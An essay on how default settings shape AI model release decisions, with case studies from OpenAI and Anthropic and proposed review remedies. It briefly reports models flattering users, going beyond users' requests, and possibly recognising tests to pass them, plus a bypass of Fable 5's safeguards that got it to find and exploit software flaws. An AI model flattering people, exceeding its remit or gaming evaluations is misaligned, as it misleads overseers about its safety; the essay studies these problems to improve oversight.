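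OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to test for sycophancy, but it is unclear whether it kept its promise of explicit approval. A published test result does not show that anyone had to approve the model's personality, or that a tester's impression could have stopped the launch despite good scores. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 preview despite finding that it went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did. The company may have weighed this finding properly, since it also found that such behaviour was rare.

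The team that raised the concern about GPT-4o is no longer separate. TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025) reported that the team's roughly 14 researchers would join the larger group that improves models after their initial training and report to its leader. The researchers may now be able to fix problems earlier, but they also work for the person responsible for the models they judge, which could make it harder for them to insist on halting a release.

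### Claude Opus 4 and a danger nobody could rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it could not confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. According to *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards.

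The company's policy at the time required the stricter safeguards for any model it had not shown to be far enough below the danger threshold. An unfinished assessment therefore led to stronger safeguards, whereas the GPT-4o testers' unresolved doubts had no effect.

However, Anthropic also described the step as a proactive decision that its policy allowed. The default explains the result if the policy required the safeguards, but if the policy only allowed them, the result came from the company's own caution.

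Another explanation is that Anthropic had prepared. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on the safeguards in anticipation of later models, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic could therefore be cautious without cancelling the launch. The decision might have been harder if the safeguards had still been months away.

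Critics also noticed changes to the rules themselves, which can make a protective default easier to satisfy while leaving it in place. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had published no definition when it launched Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In May 2025, Anthropic also amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, a change it called minor.

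### Claude Opus 4.6 and a harder judgement

Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty in February 2026, when it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for automating AI research. The assessments behind this judgment were more subjective than it wanted, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

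Anthropic handled its doubts about the two models differently. For Opus 4, it applied the higher level's safeguards without deciding whether the model had reached that level. For Opus 4.6, it decided that the model was below the threshold and added a report. The report gave outsiders more to examine than the decision alone, but the company's log does not describe it as a condition for releasing the model. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced the old rules.

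The working default may have moved towards release as it became harder to rule out that models had reached the thresholds, or Anthropic may have had better grounds for its conclusion about Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right, because the decision depended on judgements they could not repeat.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them on its own. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The company's scaling policy did not require this decision, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

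Some people took that note to mean that the policy had failed as a check on releases. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* thought this too pessimistic, since the model might pose a specific danger that called for a limited release but that the policy didn't cover. Anthropic did conclude that catastrophic risks, as its policy defines them, remained low. Either way, the written policy would have allowed the release, and people at the company chose to stop it.

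The Mythos Preview case shows that a company can depart from its default when the evidence is clear enough. Anthropic had seen the model break into real software, so it was responding to a specific danger. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compares the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2, when OpenAI was being generally cautious because it did not know what effects the model would have.

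There was less resistance to using the model inside Anthropic. Before making an early version widely available to staff on 24 February, the company reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours to make sure it would not damage company systems. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review before internal use. The model passed, and staff came to use it heavily for coding and other work. Early versions still took a few problematic actions, and the company later found weaknesses in its evaluation process. A one-day review may be long enough to find obvious faults, but it leaves little time to examine a doubt like that of the reviewer who needed several weeks.

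The decision about the public was also temporary in effect. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but it had much stronger safeguards. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards by moving people from other teams. It evidently used at least part of the delay to make a general release safer.

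### The access order of June 2026

Three days after that launch, the US government reversed the default for both models. On the evening of 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access without a licence. Until then, people could use the models unless the government acted to stop them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

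The order affected Americans too. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to cut off every customer to be sure of complying, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the problem was minor. In his letter, which Bloomberg obtained, Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s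 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Objecting took the government little effort. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Under the bill that Anthropic later circulated, the Commerce Department would instead have had to prove an imminent danger in court.

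The order left Anthropic with most of the work. The company thought the bypass exposed only routine defensive techniques, but it still trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic might have fixed the bypass anyway, but it would probably have felt less urgency if people could have kept using the model in the meantime.

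Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions in force for everyone else, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The models had been generally unavailable for 19 days.

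Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented, which suggests that the new safeguards mattered. But he also had other reasons to end the dispute. On 18 June, members of Congress had questioned the order and warned that it raised issues for American competitiveness, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody outside the process knows what made the models too dangerous or what made them safe enough to return. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was cautious or political.

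The order may still be consistent with the idea that attachment to a released model makes it hard to withdraw. Although Lutnick acted against a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, users had had only three days to grow attached to it, much as with OpenAI's April update. The officials who stopped it also did not lose any income.

The government also delayed a launch without issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI had promised an updated system card for the general release, and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. No licence requirement backed the request, but it came two weeks after the government's order to Anthropic. OpenAI may have agreed because it found the request reasonable, because it feared a similar order, or both.

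### Why these cases prove little

These decisions cannot show how often defaults affect AI releases, because they are few and became public for unusual reasons. OpenAI explained its April launch because it had gone badly, and Anthropic had good reason to publicise its own caution. If a company launched an update despite a tester's doubts and nothing went wrong, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

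The cases also lack a comparison in which the default was different. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with the same update if the Model Behavior team had needed to approve it, or whether Anthropic would have withheld Mythos Preview if it had already announced a launch date. The companies, models and dangers differ too much for one case to serve as the comparison for another.

The companies wrote most of the accounts, usually after they knew how the decision had turned out. The testers' impression that the model "felt off" seems important once users have complained. If the testers had said the same about every update for a year, and all the others had turned out well, OpenAI would have had a better reason to discount it. Georgetown Law asked who had approved the April launch and what internal reports existed about sycophancy, but even full answers would cover only one decision.

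### Records that would help

A company could learn much more from a log of every proposed release, including those it cancelled. For each one, staff would record the written default, any announced launch date, each objection and the evidence for it, and the final decision. They would have to do this before they knew the outcome. Some months later, they would add whether the company had needed to correct or withdraw the model.

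Suppose such a log covers 60 proposed updates. Testers felt uneasy about 15, and the company held back three of those and launched the other 12. The invented results below are for all 57 launched updates.

| Testers' view before launch | Updates launched | Later corrected or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Uneasy | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| Not uneasy | 45 | 3 (7%) |

In this example, the testers' unease would be a useful warning, and the company should give it more weight. If only one of the 12 updates had gone wrong (8%), their unease would have been almost useless as a warning. The company would have to leave the three updates it held back out of the comparison unless further tests showed whether they were flawed.

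This would show whether the objections had merit, but not whether the default affected how the company responded to them. To test that, the company could compare its responses to objections that testers raised before and after it announced a launch date. If it halted six in ten releases after early objections but only one in ten after late ones, the announcement might have made proceeding the default in practice. But the late objections might have concerned smaller problems, so people who did not know the dates or decisions would need to rate how serious each objection was.

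A log of objections would still omit doubts that reviewers kept to themselves. In a confidential survey after each decision, reviewers could report whether they had doubts they did not raise, and why. Their answers would help show whether they stayed silent because they lacked time, feared blame, or believed management knew better.

The best comparison would come from a company randomly assigning the default for small, easily reversed updates. Half would require approval and the other half would proceed unless someone objected, with the same reviewers and evidence for both. The company would need to include many minor changes to have enough cases. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and at that rate collecting 60 would take 12 years.

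## Ways to weaken the pull of the default

Hardly anyone has tested whether remedies for default effects work on AI release reviewers, but other organisations have tried several. A company can require every reviewer to answer, make it easier to object, collect reviewers' opinions before they see each other's, or let a test result stop the launch. Each remedy weakens only some causes of the default effect, and a few remedies work against each other.

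### Making everyone answer

Active choice mainly targets procrastination. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a large financial services company that, until November 1997, required new staff to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its retirement savings plan. The company then switched to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call was left out of the plan. After three months, 69% of the people hired in early 1997 had joined, compared with 41% of those hired in the same months of 1998. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 after three and a half.

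Many of the later recruits joined in the end, so much of the benefit was speed. Speed could matter more at a release gate, where an objection raised after the launch may be too late.

The deadline does not seem to have caused careless choices. On average, recruits who had to decide at once picked saving rates close to those similar recruits reached after 30 months under the telephone system. Their rates also showed less unexplained variation, although Carroll and colleagues note that this could mean the recruits had thought less about their own circumstances.

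The company also replaced paper with telephone calls at the same time, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new rule. Under the old rule, recruits also expected to wait until January to join if they missed the 30 days, which may have hurried some of them. But if that explained the whole difference between the two groups, they would have drawn level within a year, and they didn't.

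Only 5% of recruits failed to return the form, even though there was no penalty. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and the personnel department reminded people who forgot. The company treated a missing form as a refusal, but did not advertise this. A developer could copy this arrangement at a release gate by making the reviewer's decision part of paperwork she has to finish anyway, and by treating a blank form as a reason to wait.

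Active choice works less well when people don't know enough to choose. In Carroll and colleagues' model, it works best when people tend to procrastinate and differ widely in what suits them, while a default is better when whoever sets it understands the decision better than the people choosing. Active choice suits reviewers who have each noticed something different in a file, but not reviewers who cannot interpret the test results, because their recorded choices would only be guesses.

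A gate could go further and require signed decisions with reasons, a stronger version of the explicit approval that OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update. A missing signature can be traced to a reviewer, who can then no longer avoid blame by saying nothing. The company should ask for reasons from those who approve as well as those who object, or approving becomes the easy option again. The form also needs an answer such as "I cannot tell yet, and would need three weeks" for the fifth reviewer, who suspects that the model recognised that it was being tested.

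### Approvals that become automatic

People who approve requests all day may stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate could be correct. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous one, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding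 a human check would have stopped few more.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with the filter, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. People who click through requests without reading may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which would explain part of the decline. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

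About 62% of users had also avoided requests by turning them off at some point or clicking "don't ask again" for a type of command. Staff at an AI company could do much the same by using standing approvals or letting a colleague sign for them.

A panel that reviews four major models a year is unlikely to tire in this way. The risk is greater if the company also requires a signature for every minor update or for each of 30 checklist items. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people look more carefully when decisions are few and substantial, although users probably reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger.

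Supervising an AI agent's work can partly replace approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. This supervision depends on how easily people can stop the agent once they notice a problem.

### Making it easy to stop

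In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem can pull a cord above the assembly line. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. The worker does not have to prove that anything is wrong before pulling the cord, and the team leader helps find out.

As an equivalent, the fourth reviewer could send a short note reporting that the model gave odd answers about chemistry. An engineer would then rerun the conversations, and the launch would wait only if the question was still open on day ten. This is meant to reduce the time it takes to object, which in the earlier example was 24 hours of her own time. She would also be less exposed to blame, because she would have asked for help without accusing anyone.

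The company then has to spend time on false alarms. Suppose reviewers ask for help 20 times a year and each check takes an engineer 14 hours, for a total of 280 hours. If one concern in five is real, the company finds four serious problems and spends 70 hours for each. That is worthwhile if each is as serious as the chemistry problem, which the reviewer would have given 100 hours to stop. If only one concern in 50 is real, the company spends 700 hours for each problem it finds, and engineers may start to treat the notes as a nuisance.

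A factory that Toyota and General Motors opened together in California in 1984 provides some evidence that the cord works. Most of its workers came from a General Motors plant with a poor record that had closed two years earlier, and quality improved greatly under Toyota's methods. But the new managers also changed the training, the teams and how they treated staff, so the cord may explain only a little of the improvement.

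A formal right to stop work may go unused if stopping is unwelcome. Everyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had that right in April 2010. A pressure test on the well gave abnormal readings, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for them and work continued until a blowout killed 11 people. David Weber and colleagues titled their 2018 study of stopping work for safety *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*.

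Counts of formal stops are hard to interpret because workers often resolve a problem without invoking a right to stop. An AI company could learn more by planting a known fault in a practice review and counting how many reviewers ask for help, much as Anthropic's testers received a dangerous command.

### Opinions before discussion

Reviewers who hear each other's views before giving their own may copy one another or conclude that they are alone in their view. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often went along with a group's plainly wrong judgement of a line's length when they answered aloud, but did so much less when they wrote their answers privately. A company can collect written votes from all reviewers before they meet, then open the votes together.

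Having reviewers vote privately in writing before they discuss the launch would reduce copying. In the earlier example with two doubters, it could raise the chance of stopping the launch from 50% to 64%. If privacy also raised each doubter's probability of objecting from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance would be 84%. The drawback is that the first votes don't reflect what reviewers could have learned from each other, so reviewers should be able to change their votes after the discussion, with the original votes kept on record.

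It is harder to decide whether the votes should be anonymous. Anonymity protects people who fear blame for objecting, but signing discourages people from leaving responsibility to the rest of the panel. With only five reviewers, colleagues could guess who had asked about chemistry even if the votes were anonymous. The company could first ask reviewers about their doubts anonymously, then ask for signed decisions at the end.

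If the anonymous answers revealed two doubters, it would be safer for the chair to ask every reviewer to write down the most worrying thing in the file. If the chair only asked whether one of the doubters would like to speak, each might leave it to the other.

Some organisations try to produce disagreement by assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. This should help when everyone is reluctant to speak first. But in experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more ideas, and more original ones, when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. This was true even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the case they were making.

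The experiments measured ideas, not whether anyone stopped a dangerous plan, so an assigned critic may still be better than none. But the panel may feel it has heard the other side after an assigned critic has argued it for ten minutes. If the written votes reveal someone with real doubts, the company would probably do better to give that person more time than to appoint a critic.

### Asking the question in reverse

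None of these procedures would stop reviewers from preferring the current state for its own sake. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test addresses this by requiring anyone who opposes a change to either argue that the opposite change would be better or explain why the present level is about right. If they can do neither, that suggests status quo bias.

The number of people with access to a model can go up or down, so the reversal test applies to it. A panel that refuses to expand a trial from 5,000 users to 100,000 should say whether 500 would be better still. If not, it should be able to explain why 5,000 is a good number.

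Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which can be applied to the length of a review. Suppose staff shortages mean that a ten-day review produces only five days' worth of testing, so the company doubles the review to 20 days. Later, it fills the vacant posts. If managers then want to keep the 20 days because the extra testing has proved worthwhile, they should ask why they originally opposed a longer review.

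When deciding on the launch itself, reviewers can usefully ask whether they would withdraw the model if it were already out. The fourth reviewer can imagine finding the same odd answers a month after release. If she would want the company to take the model down for two weeks of tests, she has an even stronger reason to hold it back now, when nobody's work depends on it. Her three satisfied colleagues can ask whether the same file would persuade them to launch a model that had no launch date.

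The main objection is that change is itself disruptive. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 10 and withdrawing it would cause disruption worth 4. An unbiased reviewer would launch it if she put the risk below 10, but withdraw it only if she put the risk above 14. At a risk of 12, she would neither launch the model nor withdraw it if it were already released, and the disruption fully explains why. Disruption can't explain why a reviewer would do neither at a risk of 7, because the benefits exceed that risk and she should be willing to launch.

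The test takes five minutes and is the easiest of the remedies to use, but there is little evidence that it changes decisions. The closest evidence is the light bulb experiment described earlier, in which listing arguments for the alternative first nearly removed the advantage bulbs gained from being already fitted. Reviewers may also be more willing to withdraw a system in a hypothetical question than when real customers are complaining.

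### Thresholds fixed in advance

A threshold can stop a launch without anyone having to object. Before testing starts, the company writes down which result would halt the release, and its software blocks the release if that result occurs. This addresses both procrastination and blame, because no reviewer has to act and none can be singled out for the delay.

Suppose the company runs 100 scripted chemistry conversations and halts the launch if the model gives dangerous help in five or more. A flawed model that gives such help 10% of the time would trigger the halt in about 98% of reviews. A sound model with a 2% failure rate would trigger a false alarm in about 5% of reviews.

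The protection weakens if people can decide afterwards which failures count. If they dismiss half of the flawed model's failures as unclear questions or harmless answers, its effective failure rate drops to 5%, and the halt occurs in only 56% of reviews. Even precise written limits can be ignored. Airline crews have them for unstable approaches, and usually land anyway when they exceed them. A threshold also doesn't help the fifth reviewer, because a model that recognises its tests could pass all 100 conversations.

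Anthropic's scaling policy shows how a threshold can disappear as models approach it. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the policy's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to show. Version 3 of the policy replaced that threshold in the same month. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic had previously used that description for a higher threshold. Version 3 also dropped the language implying that the company would pause if it could not keep the risks acceptable.

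Opus 4.6 did not prompt the revision, although the timing looks suspicious. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he began pushing for the change in February 2025. The old policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

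Karnofsky believes that thresholds can work if the company can meet the requirements they trigger. In his view, the policy led Anthropic to build much stronger defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal helped bring them together. But staff generally understood the next level of requirements to include protecting the models from theft by state-backed hackers, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years.

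A company could therefore make a threshold easier to stick to by giving it a manageable consequence, such as two more weeks of tests. That would suit the chemistry problem well, but it would not be enough for a danger that nobody yet knows how to control. In that case, waiting may be the only protection, and the company also has the most to lose by waiting.

Removing a threshold also removes an obvious point at which to raise the alarm. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as fearing a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without setting off a warning.

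### Reports that cannot block a release

Karnofsky's strongest argument against automatic halts is that they discourage honest assessments. If declaring a model dangerous would force the company to stop, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it is safe. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but he expected the pressure to grow. Version 3's Risk Reports only have to describe the level of risk, so he expects it will be easier to write them candidly.

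He also thinks that a report can restrain a company without blocking anything. After Anthropic published an account of its weapons safeguards in 2025, staff who wanted to loosen them were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is useful first-hand evidence, but it dates from the old policy, when staff also had to meet a required standard, so it doesn't show that having to explain a change would be enough by itself.

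Critics reply that honest reports are worth little if they don't lead to action. The blogger thezvi, in a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that reports are more likely to be honest and complete if they cannot block a release. But he considers the lack of a gate before release the policy's most important flaw, and points out that Anthropic itself judges whether its safety arguments are strong. He also cites aysja, who argues that if a company cannot trust itself to measure abilities that might trigger a pause, its attempt to govern itself has failed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that gathering information voluntarily will not stop companies from training and releasing more powerful models.

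Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that governments would not react the same way to a report that the risk is unacceptable but the release is still justified. But they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

The disagreement depends partly on how much less candid writers are when their reports can block a release, and on how often executives act on reports they are free to ignore. Nobody has measured either. Suppose a company develops ten dangerous models. If reports can block a release, the writers admit the danger in four cases, and all four launches stop. If reports cannot block a release, the writers admit it in nine cases. Executives would then have to act on at least four of those nine reports to stop as many launches. If they acted on only two, five more dangerous models would come with an honest warning,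 but two more would reach the public.

A company might keep most of the candour and some of the protection by separating the report from the decision. The reviewers would describe the risk without recommending anything, and the launch would wait until a named executive had answered their main concerns in writing, so the executive could not approve it by doing nothing. The reviewers would still feel some pressure, knowing that a worrying report makes the executive's job harder, but their report would not by itself cancel the launch.

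Version 3 has a narrow rule of this kind. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that the company adds little to the risk its competitors already create. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require the board's approval for every model above a certain capability level, which they think would be a relatively small burden.
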